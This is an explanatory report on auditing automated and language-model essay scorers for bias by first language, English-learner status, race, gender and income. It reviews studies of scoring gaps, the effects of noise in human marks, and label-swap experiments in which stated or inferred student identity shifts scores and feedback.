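An audit should give the number of students in each group and a margin of error for every gap. The essay collection in Ormerod's *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) is large, but its test set has only 73 essays by American Indian and Alaska Native students, compared with 4,559 by white students. If the standard deviation of the differences between machine and human marks is half that of the marks themselves, the 95% margin of error for the standardized mean difference (SMD) is about 0.11 for the smaller group and 0.015 for the larger. An SMD of −0.10 for the smaller group could therefore mean either no loss or a serious one.

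Passing the 0.10 limit is weak evidence of fairness when a group is small. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a test designed to be more robust with small samples, but auditors would still need to report how uncertain the result is.

Results for each question matter because errors can cancel out across a test. In Kwako and Ormerod's study, the fine-tuned model's SMD for all students was −0.010 across 15 essay questions, but it was 0.215 on one question and 0.163 on another. A third question had an SMD of −0.312, based on only seven essays. An audit should also check the total score, because small gaps can add up. If a group loses an average of 0.09 marks on each of ten questions, its average total falls by 0.9 marks.

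Testing many groups on many questions will produce some statistically significant gaps by chance. Seven group comparisons on each of 15 questions would make 105 tests, and about five would be significant at the usual 5% level even if there were no real gaps. Kwako and Ormerod used a standard correction for this and found no significant group gap on any single question. But many of the estimates were imprecise, so the result doesn't show that every question was fair.

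Studies should also report agreement between human markers separately for each group. Suppose the quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) between machine and human marks is 0.70 for most students and 0.60 for English learners. If two human markers agree equally well on both groups, the machine is probably less accurate for English learners. If the human markers also agree less on English learners' answers, part of the drop may come from noisier human marks.

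The corrections depend on this information too, because Johnson and McCaffrey's methods assume that marking errors are equally large in every group. In their example, two people marked about 5% of the answers. At that rate, the 100 English learners in the invented class would have only five double-marked answers, far too few to estimate reliability. To test this assumption, an audit should have two people mark a much larger share of answers from small groups.

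With enough double marking, researchers can also measure accuracy against true scores instead of a single marker's judgement. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) examines one such measure. It is the proportion by which the machine reduces squared error compared with giving everyone the average mark, so a value of 1 means perfect prediction of true scores. On Johnson and McCaffrey's third reading question, which had the largest group gap, the value was only 0.62.

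When an audit finds a gap between groups, the next step is to look for its cause. *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (Madnani, Loukina and colleagues, 2017) describes RSMTool, free software that compares scores and individual text features across groups. It can show, for example, whether a feature meant to measure grammar gives one group lower values than other groups when human markers gave their answers the same mark.

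Johnson and McCaffrey traced part of the gap on their third question to specific features. Their scorer gave credit for pairs of letters, and four of the five pairs that most favoured one group came from words in the question, such as "two" and "persuasive". Students in that group repeated the question's words more often. Such a pattern can be found with statistics, but subject experts have to decide whether it reflects the skill the test is meant to measure.

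## Do some groups get lower scores than human markers would give them?

Second-language writers are an obvious group to check because their first language affects their vocabulary, sentence structure and typical mistakes. An automated scorer could give these features more or less weight than a human marker does.

### First languages in English and French tests

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, that had been fine-tuned on 480 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The model then scored 12,100 other TOEFL essays on eight topics that were not in its training data. These essays date from 2006 and 2007 and include 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 first languages.

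At least two trained markers scored each essay from 1 to 5, but the public data include only a band, either low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). Gayed sorted the model's half-point scores into the same bands. The model's band matched the human band on 77.8% of essays, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.70, and was two bands away on only two essays.

Despite these good overall figures, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages (French, German, Italian and Spanish) than to speakers of East Asian ones (Chinese, Japanese and Korean) for essays that human markers had put in the same band. The difference was 0.33 points for medium essays, 0.30 for high ones and 0.21 for low ones.

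Of the essays that human markers rated low, the model also rated low 48.3% of the 321 by European-language writers and 66.0% of the 500 by East Asian-language writers. It moved nearly all the others up to medium, so European-language writers were more likely to get a better result than the markers had given them. Among essays the markers rated high, the model's tendency to choose medium lowered students' results. Gayed's figures for each language imply that it kept about 79% of the European-language essays in the high band but only 56% of the East Asian-language ones, and moved the rest down to medium.

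The number of training essays from each language group doesn't explain the gap. Korean speakers wrote 56 and Spanish speakers wrote 52, but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Chinese speakers wrote the most, 83, and also scored below average.

Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model may be responding to features of a writer's first language that the test isn't meant to measure, or responding in ways the rubric doesn't justify. Or the essays by speakers of European languages may be better than those by speakers of East Asian languages in the same band. Each band covers three marks, and a group of stronger writers will tend to have more essays near the top of each band.

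Noise in the human marks adds to the second effect. As with any comparison of students who have the same human mark, a fair scorer will seem to favour the group with the higher average. The size of both effects can be estimated roughly. Fitting a bell curve to each region's share of low, medium and high essays puts the average human mark at about 3.57 for the European languages and 3.10 for the East Asian ones. If the human marks have a reliability of *r*, a scorer that gave every essay its true score would show this gap within a band:

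$$\text{expected gap} = r \times (\text{gap in human marks within the band}) + (1-r) \times (\text{gap in human marks overall})$$

With a reliability of 0.8, the medium band works out at 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.47, or about 0.16 points.

| Human band | Gap in the model's scores | Gap expected from an unbiased scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.22 |

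Coarse bands and noisy marks could therefore explain about half of the gap in the lower two bands and most of it in the high band. The gaps expected from these two causes would be larger if the human marks were less reliable, and smaller if the model pulled scores towards the middle, as this one did. There could still be a real bias of perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 points on the five-point scale.

The results for individual languages also suggest that much of the gap reflects how well each group writes. The last column below shows, in standard deviations, how far the model's scores were from the average for the same human band.

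| First language | Essays in the high band, according to human markers | Model's score compared with the band average |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58% | +0.29 |
| French | 42% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 42% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 36% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 32% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17% | −0.34 |

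The languages fall in almost the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Hindi speakers gained about as much as French speakers, and Arabic speakers lost about as much as Chinese speakers, so the pattern isn't simply European against East Asian. Coarse bands and noisy marks would produce this order, but so might a scorer that gave too much credit for fluent English, because the groups with the highest marks are probably also the most fluent.

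Some groups' average scores hardly changed, even though individual students lost out. The model moved 84 Japanese speakers' essays up from the low band and 91 down from the high band, so the students who lost out were the group's best writers. It also misplaced 55 medium essays by Japanese speakers. Whether those moved up or down, the group's average changed by no more than 0.06 of a band.

An earlier result is harder to explain by random marking errors. Gayed describes a 2025 study in which Liu, Qi and Lu fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 essays from the same TOEFL collection, written by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. On average, the model gave all four groups higher marks than the human markers did. The gap was largest for German speakers, with a standardised mean difference (SMD) of +0.29. Random errors mostly cancel out in an SMD because it compares the averages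 of whole groups. A model that only pulled marks towards the middle would have lowered the German speakers' average, because they were the strongest writers.

This suggests that language models over-reward something in German speakers' English. But the evidence comes from only one collection of essays, and Liu, Qi and Lu trained and tested their model on the same eight topics and four languages. German speakers' marks are also bunched in the top two bands, and dividing by a small spread may have inflated their SMD.

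A model may give some groups lower scores than human markers would if it puts more weight on grammar. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* compared Qwen with human markers on 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students. The overall scores agreed closely, but Qwen gave more weight to accurate grammar, advanced vocabulary and complex sentences than the human markers, who tolerated minor errors and cared more about content and presentation. If German speakers find English grammar easier than Japanese speakers do, this weighting would favour the German speakers even when their arguments are no better. Grammar is part of what a language test measures, so the weighting would be unfair if it gave grammar more weight than the rubric does.

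The main contrary evidence comes from the French study by Wilkens and colleagues, which found no overall bias by language or gender. Results were also similar for the versions of the test used for Canadian immigration and French citizenship. Gender made no difference even on the essays that human markers disagreed on.

The most persuasive result is the lack of bias on the essays marked by at least nine people, because averaging that many marks removes most of the noise. It fits the view that noisy human marks cause many of the gaps in other studies.

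The French result doesn't directly contradict Gayed's. When choosing the essays, the team balanced seven common languages (English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Kabyle, Portuguese and Russian) and combined all the others into one group. If the fairness check used the same groups, it could have missed lower scores for Chinese or Japanese speakers, because they would have been grouped with speakers of all the other languages.

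A scorer can also underrate individual candidates even when it doesn't underrate any language group. Human markers gave some essays with many misspellings like "mont sanc" for "mon sac" (my bag) a B1, an intermediate level, for their fluency and sentence structure. The best-performing scorer gave them an A1, the lowest level. Wilkens and colleagues suggest that one candidate, who kept typing "è" for "e", may have had a keyboard problem or poor eyesight.

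### English learners at school

Unlike TOEFL candidates, schoolchildren classed as English learners take the same tests as their classmates. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) studied 541 essays that US pupils in grades 3 and 4 (roughly ages 8 to 10) wrote about national parks and crabs. English learners made up 32% of the third-graders and 46% of the fourth-graders.

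Four scorers marked the essays on six traits, including ideas, organisation and word choice, for a total of 6 to 30 points. One was a modern version of Project Essay Grade (PEG), which uses more than 800 features and deep learning. The other three were language models from 2024 and 2025, prompted with the rubric, a description of the age group and five marked essays.

| Scorer | QWK for English learners | QWK for other pupils | Extra error for English learners, in points |
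|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.69 | 0.80 | +0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 | −0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 | −0.24 |

All four scorers agreed less well (had a lower QWK) with the human marker on English learners' essays. But only PEG made significantly larger errors on them. The language models' errors were, if anything, slightly smaller. This can happen if English learners' marks are closer together, because the same errors lower QWK more when the range of marks is narrower. A lower QWK alone is therefore weak evidence that a scorer treats English learners worse.

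Huang and Wilson ignored the direction of each error, so PEG's extra 0.69 points of error don't show whether it marked English learners too low or too high. When they compared pupils with the same human mark, being an English learner no longer made a significant difference to PEG's errors, but it now did for the language models, explaining 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation. PEG's larger errors may therefore have more to do with the level of the essays than with who wrote them. The small effects for the language models could be a subtle bias or partly the result of noise in the human marks.

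Science tests are a useful comparison because they aren't meant to measure English. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 21 short-answer questions from California's grade 8 science test, each marked 0, 1 or 2. They fine-tuned versions of BERT on answers from English learners and other students in their natural proportions, from equal numbers of each, or from only one group. For each question, every version had the same number of training answers.

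The team then asked whether the machine changed the gap between English learners and other students. These are the median gaps, in marks:

| English learners' answers available per question | Human markers | Natural mixture | Equal mixture | English learners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 (6 questions) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| About 1,000 (5 questions) | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
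| About 200 (10 questions) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

When trained on 30,000 answers, the models almost exactly reproduced the gap between English learners and other students in the human scores, whatever the mix of the two groups in the training data. This is the study's strongest evidence that a fine-tuned scorer needn't add to English learners' disadvantage. Models trained only on other students' answers produced a similar gap, with a median of 0.55.

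The statistical test adds little for the middle row. With only five questions, its *p*-value can't fall below 0.0625, so the test could not have shown a significant difference at the usual 5% level. The small changes in the medians are more informative than the lack of significance.

With only 200 answers from English learners, two of the mixtures narrowed the gap significantly, but a smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer. A scorer that gives nearly everyone the same mark will narrow any gap between groups, but it will also fail to recognise good answers. The models trained only on English learners had a median accuracy of 54%, compared with 76% for the natural mixture. The equal mixture narrowed the gap and was as accurate as the natural one, but it is unclear whether it corrected a bias in the human marks or introduced one of its own.

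Guo and colleagues measured accuracy for all students together, so their results don't show whether the models made more mistakes on English learners' answers. But the average gap between English learners and other students stayed about the same, which matters most for comparing the two groups' results.

### Race, gender and income

The best-known result on race comes from ETS, which develops TOEFL. The Hechinger Report, a US education news outlet, published figures from a June 2024 draft by Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang. Johnson and Zhang had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by students in grades 8 to 12 on the same six-point scale human markers had used. The prompt included the scoring guide but no marked examples, and GPT-4o had no information about the students' race.

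GPT-4o scored every group lower than the human markers did, with an overall average of 2.8 compared with 3.7. The difference was about 0.9 points for white, Black and Hispanic students and about 1.1 for Asian American students, who averaged 4.3 from the human markers and 3.2 from GPT-4o. Johnson and Zhang wrote that this "doesn't seem fair", but could not explain it.

Part of the explanation may be that Asian American students were the strongest writers in the collection. GPT-4o hardly used the top of the scale. It gave only three essays a 6, while the human markers gave 732. A scorer that squeezes the scale in this way takes the most from the students with the highest marks. Suppose that each extra human point was worth only two thirds of a point to GPT-4o. The Asian American average would then be:

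$$2.8 + \tfrac{2}{3}(4.3 - 3.7) = 3.2$$

That is the average they received. The two-thirds figure was chosen to fit, so the match isn't proof, but it shows squeezing could produce the whole extra penalty without any response to race. Students who deserved a 6 would still have been marked down, whatever the cause.

By the same reasoning, a narrower range of scores should have lowered Black students' scores less than white students', because human markers in this collection gave Black students lower marks on average. GPT-4o scored both groups about 0.9 points lower than the human markers did. This may mean Black students received an extra penalty that the headline comparison doesn't show, but the published differences are too heavily rounded to be sure.

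Kwako and Ormerod used the same essay collection, PERSUADE, but fine-tuned an older language model, XLNet, on the human marks. They compared the model's scores on 10,356 other essays for students who had the same human mark. The model scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys, and Black students 0.07 lower than white students. Both differences were statistically significant.

The estimates for low-income students and English learners were larger, at 0.10 standard deviations below their classmates, but they weren't statistically significant. The gaps may still exist, since both were negative on all 11 questions that had a figure for each group.

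Noise in the human marks could produce gaps of this size. Agreement between two human markers of these essays was 0.745, measured by QWK. If that approximates the reliability of one marker, the average of two would have a reliability of about 0.85. An unbiased scorer would then appear to mark Black students down by 0.07 if human markers scored them, on average, just under half a standard deviation below white students. The result therefore doesn't establish that XLNet was biased, although small real differences would matter in a test that decides who graduates.

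Asian students scored slightly higher than white students with the same human mark, but the difference of 0.07 standard deviations was not statistically significant. This result and the ETS result could be opposite even if neither model treated Asian students differently from equally good writers. Squeezing scores into a narrower range lowers a strong group's average compared with its human marks, while noise makes the same group appear to gain when students are matched by human mark.

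A different prompt may also change the result. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, tested GPT-4o on about 5,200 essays from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection of argumentative essays by US students. For each mark, they gave the model a sample essay and the percentage of essays that had received that mark. The model's scores still bunched around 3 and 4, and it gave no 6s, though the prompt listed 0.61% of essays as having received one.

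This time, the average score for Asian and Pacific Islander students did not differ significantly from the human average. The averages for most other groups did differ significantly, but every difference was small or negligible by the team's measure. The experiment therefore shows no sign of the large penalty in the ETS draft. However, the gap between two groups can change if only one group's scores change, so the experiment doesn't fully settle the question.

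Burleigh and colleagues emphasise gaps within GPT-4o's own scores: 0.71 standard deviations between Asian and Black students, 0.38 by income, 0.34 by English-learner status and 0.08 by gender. The team reports similar patterns in the human marks, so these gaps aren't evidence that GPT-4o added a bias. Standard deviations also make it hard to tell whether a gap is larger in GPT-4o's scores than in the human marks, because GPT-4o's scores were less spread out and the same gap in points would look larger in them.

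A gap in the original marks can also have several sources. *Content vs. Form* (2026) examined a gap of 0.67 points, on a 1-to-6 scale, between students from richer and poorer backgrounds. The researchers used language models to rewrite each essay in several styles while keeping its arguments. From these rewrites, they estimated that content accounted for 69% of the gap, style for 26%, and differences in how the groups' essays were judged for 5%.

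On those estimates, style accounted for about 0.17 points and different standards for about 0.03. A scorer that gave style more weight than human markers do would therefore widen the income gap, even if it applied the same standard to everyone. These estimates assume the rewritten essays kept all of the original content, which is hard to guarantee.

Short answers leave less room for style, and the evidence on them is more reassuring. Rodrigues, Xavier and colleagues (2025), in *Is GPT-4 fair?*, compared GPT-4's grades with human grades for short answers. GPT-4 tended to be more lenient than the human markers, but its grading was consistent across demographic groups, subjects and levels of question difficulty. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' science results, although Guo's team fine-tuned a model on marked answers instead of prompting a general one.

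### e-rater and the opposite error

Earlier software sometimes favoured the students whom GPT-4o marked down. ETS's essay scorer, e-rater, adds up weighted measures of features such as grammar, organisation and vocabulary. ETS researchers have studied how it scores different groups since the 1990s, when Burstein and Chodorow tested it on essays by speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Spanish.

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) looked at differences by gender, ethnicity and country. According to The Hechinger Report, e-rater tended to give TOEFL essays by test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than human markers did. One possible reason is that some had memorised well-organised paragraphs. Human markers could easily see that these were off topic, but e-rater gave credit for the organisation.

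Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, acknowledged this weakness, noting that an early version of e-rater gave its highest score to a very long essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times. ETS fixed that fault, but Zhang warned that test-takers might still raise their scores with sophisticated words and long memorised passages.

Similar differences appeared on the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, traced them partly to how humans and e-rater reach a score. Human markers seemed to apply conditional rules, while e-rater took a weighted sum of all the features. For example, a person might limit an essay to 2 out of 6 if it ignores the question, but in a weighted sum, good grammar and organisation can make up for that.

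Barkaoui and Woodworth note that the same study found e-rater seemed less severe on language than human markers. That is roughly the opposite of Qwen's tendency to reward accurate grammar and advanced vocabulary. A group that makes many small language errors could therefore score higher with e-rater than with Qwen.

The GRE used e-rater only to check the human mark, and a large disagreement between the two scores led to further review. Ramineni and Williamson report that this kept the group differences from harming test-takers' final scores.

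An experimental scorer built on BERT for a 2021 competition also gave Asian American students higher marks than human markers did, this time for answers about reading passages. These students and the TOEFL test-takers are different populations, so the results can't be combined into one trend for "Asian" writers. A school can't assume that a new scorer will have the same bias as an old one, or even a bias in the same direction.

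The table summarises the comparisons with human marks. All the language models named in it date from 2025 or earlier.

| Study | Scorer | Groups | Size and direction of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gayed | Gemma 3, fine-tuned | European and East Asian first languages | European-language writers 0.21 to 0.33 points higher within the same human band |
| Liu, Qi and Lu | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | Four first languages | Higher than human marks for all four, most for German speakers (SMD +0.29) |
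| Wilkens and colleagues | Eight scorers of French essays | Language and gender | No bias in the full set or in the essays with at least nine markers |
| Huang and Wilson | PEG | English learners | Errors 0.69 points larger, direction not measured |
| Huang and Wilson | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | English learners | Total-score errors not significantly larger; small effects at the same human mark, direction not measured |
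| Guo and colleagues | BERT, fine-tuned | English learners in science | Human gap almost unchanged with large training sets; narrower with some small ones |
| ETS draft, in The Hechinger Report | GPT-4o, no examples | Race and ethnicity | Asian American students about 1.1 points below human marks; white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 below |
| Kwako and Ormerod | XLNet, fine-tuned | Gender and race | At the same human mark, girls 0.06 standard deviations above boys; Black students 0.07 below white students |
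| Burleigh and colleagues | GPT-4o, with examples | Race, gender, income and English learners | Small or negligible differences from human marks in every group |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | GPT-4 | Demographic groups, short answers | More lenient than human markers, but consistent across groups |
| Bridgeman and colleagues | e-rater | TOEFL test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong | Higher than human marks |

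## Does the scorer react to who it thinks the student is?

When a scorer treats two groups differently, it may be responding to their writing or to an idea of who the writer is. A teacher's prompt may tell a language model that a student is an English learner, or a learning platform may pass on details from its records. The model may also infer such details from the writing.

Researchers use label-swap experiments to test how telling the model about the student affects its scores. They give the model the same text repeatedly, change only the description of the student, and compare the average scores. Because the text stays the same, neither ability nor writing style can explain a difference in scores.

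### Why one pair of outputs isn't enough

Hardy asked ChatGPT to score a third-grader's story twice, changing one word of the prompt from "White" to "Black". The "White" student got 1 out of 2 and the "Black" student got 0. ChatGPT also found "several" spelling and grammar errors in the first case and "numerous" ones in the second.

The label may have caused the difference, but ChatGPT can also give different scores to identical prompts. Suppose it gives this story 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever the label:

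$$P(\text{"White" higher}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4} \qquad P(\text{"Black" higher}) = \tfrac{1}{4} \qquad P(\text{equal}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A quarter of such experiments would then favour the "White" student even though the model ignored race. Repetition reduces this problem. If σ is the spread of scores for the same prompt and *n* is the number of runs with each label, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

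$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

With σ = 0.5, the standard error of the difference between labels is 0.71 points for one run per label and 0.10 for 50. Even 50 runs per label would only show how the label affects this story's score. Hardy presents the pair as an illustration and notes that a teacher may generate only one response. If that response is the 0, the student loses the mark whether prejudice or chance caused it.

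### Scores for students with labels

In an early test, Warr, Oster and Isaac gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical student writing with different descriptions of the student (*Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, 2023). Mentioning race raised scores compared with a control prompt, but scores didn't differ significantly between students described as Black and as White.

Wealth and schooling made more difference. Mishra (2023), in *BAIS*, reports substantial gaps between students described as low-income or attending public schools and affluent students at elite private schools. Warr and her co-authors interpret this as implicit racial bias, because these descriptions can hint at race. But ChatGPT may have been responding to wealth or the school's prestige.

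Bias was also more likely when the descriptions changed within a single chat, where information about earlier students stays in the model's context. A teacher who marks a whole class in one chat creates similar conditions. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), a study of reports from graduate software engineering courses, recommends a separate session for each piece of work because earlier grading can bias later grades.

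More recently, demographic labels have sometimes raised scores. *Fairness vs. Overcorrection*, presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 score writing by 652 adolescents under four conditions: the writing alone, with demographic details, with a five-criterion rubric, and with both. The demographic details raised scores for several groups, including transgender and LGBQ+ students.

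The researchers suggest that newer models may overcorrect for bias. It would be overcorrection only if the scores without labels were already fair. If the models had underrated these students, the labels might have brought their scores closer to what they deserved. Either way, two students who wrote the same text could get different marks.

Adding the rubric lowered scores. When the models had both the rubric and the demographic details, scores did not differ significantly from those for the writing alone, although the result was close to the usual threshold (*p* = 0.054). The two effects roughly cancelled out in the average, but the rubric may not have removed the leniency, because a rubric that lowers every score by the same amount leaves the advantage of a favoured label unchanged.

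The best evidence on current models is Popov's *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026). Popov had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing in four of his own texts from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen", and repeated each combination of model, text and filename 152 times. The table shows how many points higher or lower the "Chen" version scored.

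| Text | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching-certificate assignment | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Section of a book | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Article on junior chess | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Economics exam answer | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| **Average** | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The average differences are tiny, but several individual texts show larger ones. Gemini took 0.35 points off the book section when the filename mentioned Chen, but added 0.24 to the exam answer. The exam answer, about a mathematical model of competition, was the only text that all three models scored at least slightly higher under "Chen". A stereotype about mathematics could explain this, but one text isn't enough to tell.

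Small average differences can also hide larger changes in individual scores. Three values (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) made up 76% of Claude's scores. An average loss of 0.2 points could therefore mean that a text usually keeps its score but drops from 4.5 to 3.5 in one run in five.

Popov repeated the experiment on 90 texts written by language models, with two more labels. For GPT-6.1 Sol, about 64% of the variation due to labels was consistent across texts, compared with 63% for Gemini and only 18% for Claude. The rest depended on the combination of label and text. An audit that reports only the average effect of a name could miss most of the effect of labels on Claude.

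These were ratings of writing quality without a rubric. Popov put the filename in the prompt because his software removed it from uploaded files. In a small test with one text, uploading the file changed the effect of the label, so a school would need to test its own marking set-up.

### Nationality and political opinions

A writer's nationality can matter far more when the topic is political. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten descriptions of its source, for a total of 192,000 ratings. When the models were told nothing about the source, average agreement was above 90% for most pairings of writing model and rating model.

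Models agreed less with a statement when it was attributed to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner's average agreement fell by 6.18 points out of 100 across all topics and by 24.43 points on international politics. On the political topics, Grok 2's fell by 14.22 points and o3-mini's by 2.64. Mistral's fell by 4.51 points, but this drop was not statistically significant.

In one example, DeepSeek's agreement score for a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should hold the Chinese government's view. But its agreement scores for statements about the war in Gaza were slightly higher when the writer was described as Chinese.

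These ratings measure agreement, not the quality of an argument. If agreement affected a model's marks, a Chinese student who defended an unexpected position might lose marks that a classmate would keep. Nobody appears to have tested this with real essays and a rubric.

### Praise and criticism in written feedback

Labels can also affect the advice students receive. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B) for revision advice on 600 persuasive essays by US eighth-graders. They then added one sentence to the prompt, such as "The student is Black / African American", and compared the words in the feedback.

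| Description and comparison | Words that became more common | Words that became less common |
|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with White | great, powerful, experience | evidence, claim, unclear |
| Hispanic, compared with White | English, formal, family | evidence, claim, reasoning |
| English learner, compared with no description | spelling, verb, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Learning disability, compared with no description | great, easier, shorter | reasoning, analysis, vague |
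| Low achievement, compared with high achievement | error, unclear, should | compelling, potential, excellent |

The labels changed the content of the feedback as well as its tone, even though the essays were identical. Essays attributed to Black students and students with learning disabilities got more praise and less criticism of their arguments. Those attributed to English learners got more language corrections, and those attributed to low achievers got blunter comments. In most cases, these essays got less advice about evidence or reasoning than those in the comparison group.

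Tan and colleagues also measured how much of the feedback consisted of the 20 words most typical of each label. Describing a student as Black raised the share of words typical of that label from about 1.0% to 2.9%. For English learners, the share rose from 4.9% to 8.7%. These increases are probably somewhat too large, because the team chose the words for being common in the same feedback it then measured, rather than in a separate set.

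Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit labels. This matters because a learning platform is more likely to give the scorer a student's name than a sentence stating the student's race. But some platforms also hold records of language status, disabilities and past achievement, which could act as explicit labels.

Some newer models also react to gender. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, asked six models for feedback on 600 essays and changed the student from John at an all-boys school to Emily at an all-girls school. They compared embeddings of the feedback to measure how far its meaning shifted. The shift was small for GPT-5 mini (an effect size of about 0.2), moderate for GPT-4o mini (0.6) and large for Llama 3 8B (1.1 to 1.2). Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no significant shift.

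Random variation is unlikely to explain the difference, because asking for feedback on the same unchanged essays again produced almost no shift beyond chance. Some of the difference may be trivial, since greeting Emily by name, for example, changes the embedding even when the advice stays the same. But the researchers also found more substantial differences in wording. With male cues, more comments left choices to the student, while with female cues, more comments were controlling.

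### Inferring identity from the writing

A student's text can hint at their identity even when the prompt doesn't state it. Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024) wrote a paragraph as if by a seventh-grader getting ready to study, then made a second version that changed the student's music from "classical" to "rap". Five models each scored both versions 50 times. The "classical" version averaged 0.1 to 2.2 points higher out of 100, but only GPT-4 Turbo's gap of 1.7 points was statistically significant.

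All five gaps pointed the same way, which would happen by chance about once in 16 tries if the models scored independently. The researchers interpret the result as racism, but a model could also associate classical music with concentration, since the paragraph was about study habits.

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues at Monash University (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could infer students' demographics from real essays. They used 5,592 of the more than 25,000 essays in the PERSUADE collection. GPT-4o predicted each student's gender and whether the student was a native English speaker. In a separate session, it scored the essays from 1 to 6.

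GPT-4o guessed gender for only about 8% of essays, but it guessed language background for nearly all of them and was right 82% of the time on average. But because 90% of the students were native speakers, always guessing "native" would have been more accurate on five of the six essay topics.

The exception was an essay topic on distance learning, where a quarter of the students were non-native speakers. GPT-4o was right 86% of the time on that topic, compared with 75% for always guessing "native". GPT-4o could therefore partly infer language background, though its overall accuracy overstates this ability.

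Yang and colleagues then compared scoring errors for the students GPT-4o had identified correctly and those it had not. The typical error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers among the students it had identified correctly, but 0.04 points smaller among the rest.

It is less clear whether the non-native speakers' scores were too high or too low. The team's regression includes negative average errors, so it must use signed errors, but the team doesn't say whether a positive error means a score above or below the human one. GPT-4o marked the same essay collection harshly in the ETS draft, which makes a penalty more likely, although the prompts were different.

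### Does the guess cause the error?

GPT-4o scored the essays in a separate session, without access to its earlier guess about the student. It may have inferred the same thing again while scoring, but the essay itself could also explain both the correct guess and the larger scoring error.

An essay with many features that come from the writer's first language is easier to recognise as a non-native speaker's. It may also be harder to score accurately, especially for a model that gives grammar too much or too little weight.

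An invented scorer shows how this could work. Suppose its error depends only on *m*, the number of such features in the essay:

$$\text{error} = 0.25 + 0.05m$$

Suppose also that GPT-4o guesses "non-native" whenever an essay has at least three of these features. The last column below shows the average errors implied by Yang and colleagues' regression. "Wrong" includes the few cases where GPT-4o was uncertain.

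| Student | GPT-4o's guess | Features in the invented example | Error in the invented example | Error from the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | Right | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Native speaker | Wrong | 4 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Non-native speaker | Wrong | 2 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Non-native speaker | Right | 9 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The match shows that a scorer with no concept of a first language could produce the whole pattern. It isn't evidence for the formula, because the numbers of features are made up to fit. Non-native speakers whom GPT-4o identifies correctly tend to have the most distinctive writing, while those it misses write more like native speakers, so comparing the two groups means comparing different kinds of essays.

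The results also varied by topic. On three topics, the error was significantly higher for non-native speakers who were correctly identified than for those who were not. It was significantly lower on another topic, and the other two showed no clear effect. Some topics had only about 30 non-native speakers, so the estimates for those topics are imprecise.

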